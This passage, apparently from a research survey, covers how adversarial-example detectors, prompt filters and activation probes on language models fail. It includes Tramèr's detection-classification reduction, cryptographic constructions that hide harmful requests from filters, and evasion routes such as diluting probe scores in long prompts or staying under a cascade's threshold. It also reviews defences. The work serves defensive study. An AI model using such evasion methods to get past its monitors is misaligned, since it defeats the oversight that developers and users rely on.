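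For example, suppose each input is a single number. The system answers "cat" up to −0.5 and "dog" from 0.5 upwards, and rejects everything in between. A cat is at −0.6 and ε is 1, so the attacker can reach anything from −1.6 to 0.4. Everywhere in that range the system either answers "cat" or rejects, so it is robust on this input.

Now the attacker moves the input by 0.5, to −0.1. The system rejects this input, and the classifier searches from −0.6 to 0.4. The accepted inputs in that range all lie between −0.6 and −0.5, so the answer is "cat". If the attacker instead moved the input by 0.7, to 0.1, the search would run from −0.4 to 0.6 and find only inputs labelled "dog".

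Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

### The reverse construction

Tramèr also proved a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts an image z within ε of x, the image halfway between x and z must have the same class as z. That halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always answers y, the correct class of x, so z is classified as y too.

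Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, which is slightly too general, because the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point exists for images under both the maximum-per-pixel and the Euclidean distance, but not for two words that differ in a single letter.

The factor of two fits the best results for defences with mathematical guarantees at the time. One classifier had a provable robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

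### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few designers had reported robust accuracy with detection, so for most of them he estimated it from other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classification error)

One CIFAR-10 detector with a Euclidean budget of 4.0 had a 20% false positive rate, missed at most 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of ordinary images. Subtracting these rates from 100% leaves at least 56%. By the theorem, the detector therefore implied a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0, where the best known classifier had 10%.

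For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any then known, usually by a wide margin. The margin was smaller for three of the twelve. Grosse and colleagues' detector implied 98% on MNIST against a best known 94%, Feinman and colleagues' implied 43% against 36%, and Yu and colleagues' implied 7% against 5%. Many of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as if they covered every attack within the budget. The comparison therefore shows how strong the designers' claims would have been if their results had held for all such attacks.

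The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions. Its claimed performance implied a robust accuracy of 66% at 4/255, below the 79% that classifiers had already reached. Yet Tramèr and colleagues had cut its detection rate to 0%, so a detection claim can be consistent with the theorem and still be wrong.

### How robust are image classifiers now?

According to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71% when an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The same network classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly. An influential adversarially trained network from 2018 reaches 44% under attack, and the best networks from 2021 reach about 66%. The top network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

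These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack can always lower them. One rival scored 75.28% on the ranking's standard set of attacks but fell to 73.10% under a stronger one.

Harder image datasets leave much more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best ImageNet model reaches about 62% at the smaller budget of 4/255.

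Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel examined 186 robust models and, where the exact same design had a published accuracy without adversarial training, compared the two accuracies. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the image collection and budget.

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some old detection claims might now be plausible. The table checks detectors by five groups in the survey: Ma and Liu, Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. Current figures are rarely available at exactly the implied budget. But a model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so its score at a smaller budget is an upper limit on its score at the implied budget.

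| Detector | Implied classifier | Best in Tramèr's survey | Best now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu (CIFAR-10) | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | At most 95.2% |
| Lee and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | At most 73.7% |
| Li and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | At most 73.7% |
| Yin and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 90% at Euclidean 0.85 | 66% | At most 87.3% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (ImageNet) | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | At most 62.1% |

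The limit in the first row is the highest accuracy that any model in the CIFAR-10 ranking achieves on ordinary images. All five claims would still be breakthroughs today.

The converse, applied to the best current CIFAR-10 classifier, would produce a detector with about 74% robust accuracy at 16/255, if no stronger attack lowers the classifier's score. But the detector would be very slow, and would reject or misclassify about 26% of ordinary images.

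### What the reduction leaves open

**Computing time.** The classifier in Tramèr's proof may be far too slow to use. On a CIFAR-10 picture with a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so the classifier may have to check up to 9³⁰⁷² (about 10²⁹³¹) images. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A fast, robust detector could therefore exist for a task on which every robust classifier is slow. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible, but the theorem doesn't show that learning a robust detector for those tasks is also infeasible.

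Tramèr doubts that this gap matters much for images. The construction needs no extra training data, and data seems to be the scarcer resource. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but fail on new ones. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier fits this view, because its designers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data.

Still, extra computation can help a defender in principle. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can do better than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task in which one input can have many valid answers, so it is weak evidence that extra computation helps with photographs.

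The proof also needs a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality. Some attackers place a conspicuous patch on an image, and researchers usually measure these attacks by the size of the patch. Suppose an attacker puts one small patch in the top left corner of a picture, then another in the bottom right. Each step is small, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover nearly the whole picture. Patch size therefore violates the triangle inequality, so the proof doesn't apply to attacks measured this way.

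Harmful requests to a language model are even further from the theorem's setting. Someone writing one doesn't have to start from a harmless prompt and change it slightly, so there may be no original input and no perturbation budget.

Gluch and colleagues have a theorem for classification that does not use any notion of distance. For every classification task that is learnable with modest resources, there is an attack that works against every defender, a defence that works against every attacker, or both, provided the opponent has only roughly the square root of the computing resources. If one side uses a trillion operations, the guarantee applies only when the other uses well below a million.

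The theorem doesn't show which of the two exists for a given task, and its guarantees can be weak. At one setting, a successful defence only has to keep an attacker's error rate to 54%, or flag the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from the ordinary rate by 0.1 percentage points.

### Prompts that a filter cannot recognise

Ball and colleagues studied external filters that decide whether each prompt may reach a language model. The designers can query the model while developing the filter, but the filter in use lacks full access to the model's weights or architecture. It must accept nearly all ordinary prompts. It should also need much less computation than the model, because otherwise, the researchers argue, the developer might as well build a second model to replace the untrusted one.

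Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, a product of two secret primes:

solution = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can divide the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With a very large n, nobody knows a shortcut that doesn't use the primes.

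In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The encrypted text looks random, so it can replace the random choices used to compose an ordinary prompt. The model can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

"Much faster" is a strong condition. If the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about tᶜ steps, for some unspecified constant c between 0 and 1. If c were 1/2 and t were a million, the limit would be about a thousand steps. The theorem may therefore not cover a filter that uses only slightly less computation than the model.

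Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation, even one more powerful than the model. But they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

| What hides the request | Assumption | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle that the model solves | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| A secret key shared by model and attacker | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All that run in polynomial time |
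| A public key, with the matching secret key in the model | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |

Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The models are also artificial. Ball and colleagues call the models' behaviour contrived, but defend the results by noting that weaknesses which once looked contrived have led to real attacks. That is a fair reason not to promise that an external filter will work for every possible model, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces a model with such a weakness.

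A filter that checks the model's answers faces a similar limit. Ball and colleagues proved that for some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model. The result matters only where harm is hard to judge from the answer itself. In their construction, another time-lock puzzle hides the harm.

### Does this cover monitors that read activations?

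The theorems do not cover monitors that read a model's internals. In the puzzle construction, a fast filter fails because it lacks the time to find the solution. An activation probe doesn't have to find it, because the model has already done so by the time it acts on the request. In the two key-based constructions, the filter fails because it lacks the secret key, which the model uses to decode the request. In all three cases, the model's inner computation contains information that the filter can't extract from the prompt.

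A probe could still fail, because the decoded request might appear in the activations in a form that a small classifier can't recognise, and an attacker might be able to influence that form. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety, but they don't prove that access would be enough.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) attempts a similar proof for activation probes. It describes a network that misbehaves on a secret set of inputs, chosen by a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, so nobody outside the network could efficiently predict which new inputs belong to the set. But the proof assumes that the network's own computation of that function is hidden, and a probe might be able to read the result directly. The paper offers only a conjecture for the case where the internals are accessible.

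Closing the gap would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a stronger tool that rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) reports that Christiano and colleagues used this tool to prove a limit on the related task of removing hidden behaviour from a model, even for defenders who can see the weights. No comparable result yet applies to activation probes.

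### Which parts of the argument have proofs?

Part of the general case against detectors has been proved. Logically, a detector cannot give the attacker more options. Tramèr's reduction is a theorem, and the limits on external filters are theorems under cryptographic assumptions.

The reduction gives reason to doubt real detectors only because researchers have failed, in more than a decade of trying, to build a highly robust image classifier. If they succeeded, the same theory would show how to build a highly robust detector, though possibly a slow one.

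The claim that an attacker can imitate a particular signal on a trained network also rests on experiments, because no theorem guarantees that a suitable image exists within the budget or that a search will find it. The attacks on image detectors showed both for the systems they targeted. Establishing the same for a language model's activations requires separate experiments.

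## Does the argument apply to activation probes on language models?

An activation probe on a language model works much like the detectors that read an image classifier's inner layers, so in principle an attacker could write a request that keeps the probe's score low. How easy this is in practice depends on how text differs from images and on how much the attacker can see.

### How a probe works

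A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of activations, often several thousand of them. To build a probe, developers choose one or more layers and collect the activations for example texts labelled harmful or harmless. If hₜ is the list of activations for token t, a linear probe gives that token the score

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

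Training the probe sets the weights w (one for each activation) and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and one with activations (0.5, 1) would score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

A probe scores each token but has to give one verdict for the whole text, so it must combine the scores. The simplest ways are to use only the last token's score or to average the scores of all the tokens. Suppose that each of the ten tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a message if its average is above 0. If the request is in a 20-token message, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a 1,000-token message, the average is −0.95 and the probe accepts it.

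Taking the highest score instead would catch the request in both messages, but it would also let a single chance error cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless message of 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, while a harmless document of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. A compromise is to average the scores within every run of ten tokens and take the highest average. A single stray token with a score of 4 then gives at most −0.5, while the harmful request still gives 4.

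An attention probe learns which tokens to count most:

score = Σₜ exp(q · hₜ) (v · hₜ) / Σₜ exp(q · hₜ)

Here q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what it contributes to the score.

### Why developers want probes

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation. If that monitor is as capable as the model it watches, it can double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calculates that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

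*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared the accuracy of the two approaches. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They were trained on artificial conversations, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested on six other datasets.

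The probes reached an average AUC above 91%, comparable to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors were good enough to justify acting on users directly. They recommended probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a closer check.

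One weakness of this comparison is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes conversations. However, human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

Probes also make different mistakes from monitors that read the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language-model monitor to a probe could improve results even when the monitor alone was worse than the probe. In one combination, an eight-billion-parameter monitor read only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain, and the pair did as well as the monitor did alone when reading every conversation.

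Anthropic has tested a similar combination on live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on activations from every layer of one of its Claude models and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

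In December 2025 they ran a two-stage system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screened everything and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges combined both monitors:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

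### Probes on prompts to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes in detail Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many similar questions.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probe designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. The table shows how several designs performed on long prompts.

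| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
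| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

These results match the arithmetic above. Averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal from the harmful request, and using only the highest-scoring tokens caused many false alarms. Averaging over ten tokens at a time avoided both problems and performed similarly to the probe trained on long prompts. An automated search over about 2,500 probe programs found another design that did about as well, missing 4.8% of long attacks and flagging 1.7% of long ordinary prompts.

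Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token design for further tests. The comparison below is between that design and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts by reading them.

| Test prompts | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
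| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming prompts missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The probe missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks than of plain attacks, perhaps because the wording of a jailbreak is itself unusual. On prompts from automated red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, the probe missed about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

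The probe's overall error was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures look much better than some of the rows above because the measure counts a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting may be sensible for a service where attacks are rare, but it means a monitor can miss two-fifths of one kind of attack and still have a low overall error.

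One probe design missed only 3.9% of the red-teaming prompts, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. All the monitors were tested on the same fixed set of prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how a probe would perform against an attacker who tailors prompts to it. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

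Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, which uses two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt
- above the upper threshold, it flags the prompt
- between them, it asks the language model to decide

When the probe forwarded about 8% of prompts to the second monitor, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A cascade could also outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

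These gains were measured on fixed test prompts, and an attacker may be able to bypass the more capable monitor altogether. If the lower threshold is −2, a harmful prompt with a probe score of −2.5 never reaches the language model, even if that model would easily have recognised it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn about this weakness in their own two-stage monitors. Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder but uses more compute, because more ordinary prompts go to the language model.

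### From images to text

The argument applies to language models in at least some settings. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised inputs can evade activation-based monitors. How much this matters for a deployed probe depends on which parts of the argument hold for that probe.

A harmful request usually has no perturbation budget, because there is no original text that it has to resemble. The attacker can reword it completely, make it longer or split it across a conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the attacker has far more freedom than a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows. Without a budget, guarantees like that of Zhang and colleagues' margin detector are also impossible.

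Text is discrete, which helps the defender. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but has to change text by whole tokens. A gradient can still show which way to move a token's embedding, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. This makes the search for text that evades the probe slower and less reliable, but still possible, since some search methods need no gradient.

The defender also benefits because the attacker needs a useful answer. An attack on a ten-class image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives any of nine wrong answers, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a correct, detailed answer from the model. If the probe reads the same activations that the model uses to produce the answer, lowering the probe's score should make the answer worse. Bailey and colleagues found this effect when the task was writing database code, where evading the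 monitor reduced the model's performance.

But a probe isn't trained to use those activations specifically. It learns to use whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a question from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but removing the word "emergency" reversed the classification. The word affected the probe's classification far more than it affected the meaning of the question. To the extent that a probe's score depends on such cues, it resembles Detector A in the two-dimensional example, whose signal the attacker could change without affecting the classifier's decision.

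The attacker's limited access is probably the defender's biggest advantage. Users of a hosted model see its answers and refusals, but seldom its activations or the probe's weights or score. They therefore cannot compute the gradients that most of the successful image attacks relied on. The provider can also limit repeated attempts or close an account, which the standard image experiments do not model.

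This advantage is smaller when the model's weights are public, because anyone can then compute the activations. People who run the model on their own computers can leave the probe out, so the risk is greater for a company that offers a public model as a service and adds its own secret probe. In Carlini and Wagner's image experiments, most attacks made against a similar detector also evaded the secret one. The same may not be true of text, but the result is a reason not to rely on secrecy.

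The need to keep false alarms rare favours the attacker. Many of the image experiments allowed a detector to flag 5% of ordinary inputs, while Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of all queries. To flag so few, a developer has to set a high threshold, which makes it easier for harmful requests to score below it.

### Are probes harder to fool than text classifiers?

Anthropic argues that attackers can trick a model's final output much more easily than they can manipulate its internal representations. However, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had earlier suggested that probes might do worse under direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because probes sit inside the model under attack. A text that changes the model's behavior also changes the activations that the probe uses. The group's tests could not settle the question because the people who wrote the test attacks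 did not know about the probes.

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, provides the best direct evidence for Anthropic's view. It compared simple probes with text classifiers and found that the probes were about as accurate on ordinary tests and more robust to adversarial attacks at every level of attacker access. This is compatible with the findings of Bailey and colleagues, since a probe can be harder to fool than a text classifier and still fail against a determined attacker. For a developer choosing between the two, this comparison may matter more than whether an attacker can evade either one.

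*Activation Monitoring* also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues likewise found that two separate classifiers' scores on attacks agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. An attacker facing both a probe and a classifier may therefore have to evade two rather different monitors. In the image experiments, such combinations usually made attacks harder without preventing them.

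Anthropic had red-teamers try to break such a combination. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack got answers to all eight with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. This is good evidence that the whole system is hard to break for people who can only send it messages.

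The tests are weaker evidence about the probe. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had 0.0088 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, and the new one had 0.0051. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be nearly even, so the lower rate could easily be luck. The tests do show that replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe that uses much less compute did not make the system obviously easier to break.

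### Typing errors and unfamiliar text

Probes can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and then added about three common typos to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or using the wrong punctuation mark. A probe that read only the last token caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 85.4% after the typos were added. Its AUC fell by only about half a point, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would hardly have noticed the drop in detection.

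The language model itself usually coped. Another model, acting as a judge, compared responses to clean and misspelt prompts and found that the intent had survived in 94.6% of pairs, including pairs with much heavier misspelling. The activations changed far more than this would suggest. At the mistyped token, their direction turned by 43° to 56° on average, while their overall size stayed about the same. If that size is R and the direction turns by an angle θ, a linear probe's score can change by at most

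‖w‖ × 2R × sin(θ/2)

For a turn of 50°, this limit is about 0.85 × ‖w‖ × R. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A wrong key ten tokens before the end of a message turned the last token's activations by 4.7°, which lowers the limit to about 0.08 × ‖w‖ × R. A probe that reads a single token is therefore most exposed to slips close to that token.

Reading more positions helped, but how the probe combined them also mattered. The table gives the loss in detection at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points.

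| Probe | About three slips | Every second word misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Most of the typos in the middle column were near the end of the message, where the single-token probe reads. Averaging over the whole message diluted their effect. When every second word had a typo, the average itself shifted, and the neural network that relied on it lost more points than any other probe. A more complex classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe.

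Unfamiliar kinds of text were an even bigger problem. David and colleagues drew their examples from 29 datasets, and the single-token probe's AUC was 99.8% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When they left one dataset out of the training and tested on it, the AUCs of the five designs fell to between 81% and 92%, with no typos added. So a probe that looks nearly perfect on familiar data can do much worse on the messages people actually send, even without an attacker.

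### The same prompt on different runs

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations on two runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With rounding to three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding 4 + 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. The order of addition inside a language model can depend on how many requests the server processes together.

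Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how the number of requests processed together and the precision of the arithmetic affected 768 probes for three language models. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed between runs. Changes this rare are unlikely to trouble a developer, but they also add little randomness to hinder an attacker's search.

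Verdicts changed more often when the probes read the model's answer. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. Most of the verdict changes occurred because rounding sometimes led the model to generate a different word, after which the two answers diverged. Where the answers had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

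These probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false positive rates on harder examples, where more scores lie close to the threshold.

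## What makes a monitor harder to evade, and at what cost?

An attacker has to work out how the monitor's signal depends on the input, then find an input that fools the model and still looks ordinary to the monitor. Retraining the monitor or the model is meant to reduce the number of such inputs. Broken gradients, secret parameters and query limits make these inputs harder to find without removing them.

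### Training the detector against informed attacks

A developer can attack the classifier and the current detector together, mix the resulting images with an equal number of ordinary ones, and update the detector to tell the two groups apart. The next round attacks the updated detector. The classifier stays the same throughout. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, write the goal as

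minimise over φ: average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(x + δ) + L_D(x + δ) ]

Here φ is the detector's weights, δ is the attacker's change, L is the classifier's loss and L_D is the detector's. The attacker picks the change that raises both losses most, and the developer then adjusts φ to lower the detector's loss.

Their detector is a second image network that reads the raw image and uses nothing from the classifier's inner layers. They trained six versions on each of three image datasets. The attacker had white-box access, a budget of 16/255 and the improved search of Bryniarski and colleagues. Before retraining, every detector perfectly separated standard attacks from ordinary images, but at a 5% false positive rate this attacker succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets. After retraining, the attacker succeeded about 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never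 on the others.

These results are far better than the small logit detector's, which still caught only 2.9% of new attacks after 25 rounds of retraining. One reason could be that this detector takes the whole picture as input instead of 20 numbers. But there are also signs that the attacks were too weak. Detection generally improved as the perturbation budget grew, even though a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. No detector missed more than 6% of attacks at 16/255, while the highest miss rate at any budget was 17%.

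Tramèr's reduction gives another reason for doubt. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers was 94% accurate, and its detector missed almost no attacks at a 5% false positive rate. If that held for every attack within the budget, the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 89% at 16/255. The reduction would then imply that a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, though it might be very slow. The best classifier known reaches 73.7% at 8/255.

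Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test of these detectors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refuted most proposed defences, so results that have not been re-tested deserve some caution.

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested an earlier design by Yin and colleagues, which has one adversarially trained detector per class. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and that class's detector must then accept the image. The original attack used part of its perturbation budget to raise the scores of other classes' detectors, which was unnecessary. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. In a second version, which uses the detectors themselves to classify the image,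 robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training of a classifier achieves without a detector. Longer searches lowered the figures by only about one point. Training the detectors therefore seems to have given real protection, but much less than the first tests suggested.

The main drawback of this training is that it needs a lot of computation, because every step includes a full attack on two networks. Lapid and colleagues therefore used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also argue that the training does not reduce accuracy, since the classifier does not change. But that leaves out the mistakes of the detector, which rejects one ordinary image in 20 at this threshold.

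### Making the model itself robust

Adversarial training of the classifier uses a similar loop, but updates the classifier to label attacked images correctly. Patterns that an attacker can add or erase within the budget help little in this training, so the network learns to rely more on features that only a visible change can alter. An attacker may then have to make a picture of a dog look like a cat to give it the activations of a cat, and a small budget does not allow that much change.

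Yin and colleagues' detectors provide some evidence for this. When the researchers changed images without limit to raise one detector's score, the images became recognisable pictures of that detector's class. Robust models have also held up better in re-tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from a 2018 conference. Six fell below 10% accuracy, but a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training kept 47% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to about 8/255 of its range.

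However, standard adversarial training penalises only wrong labels. An activation with little influence on the label might remain easy to change, and a detector that uses it would then gain little from the training. How much a robust classifier helps therefore depends on the signal the detector uses. A robust classifier greatly helped the layer-inconsistency detector in *A Few Large Shifts*.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that the training did not cover, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out for networks trained on attacks that could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

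For language models, activation consistency training acts on the activations directly. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions of the same requests. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

Σ over layers ℓ and tokens t of ‖h(disguised)ₗₜ − h₀(plain)ₗₜ‖²

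Here h₀ denotes the original model's activations, and h denotes those of the model being trained. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, typically about six, which mark where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A similar term for ordinary prompts keeps the model's other behaviour from drifting.

In the earlier example of a linear probe, a token with activations (3, 1) scored 4 and one with activations (0.5, 1) scored −1. If the first came from a plain request and the second from its disguised version, a probe with a threshold of 0 would flag only the plain request. Consistency training would move the disguised request's activations towards those of the plain one, raising its score.

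Shah and colleagues, however, measured whether the model itself refused, and did not test a probe. They used attackers trained separately on each defended model. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. "Output training" teaches the model to answer a disguised request as it answered the plain one, without constraining its activations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

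| Model | No defence | Output training | Activation training | MMLU before and after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

Activation training did at least as well as output training on every model, using only about 100 pairs of harmful requests per model. It lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, more than output training did. It worked less well against instructions hidden in text the model had to process, where informed attackers still succeeded on 37% to nearly 100% of examples. None of these attackers could compute gradients through the defended model, so the results do not cover white-box access.

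A developer can also train the model against the probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that this made language models more robust to attacks when the developers kept updating the probes as the model changed, even though the training included no attacks.

### Breaking the gradient

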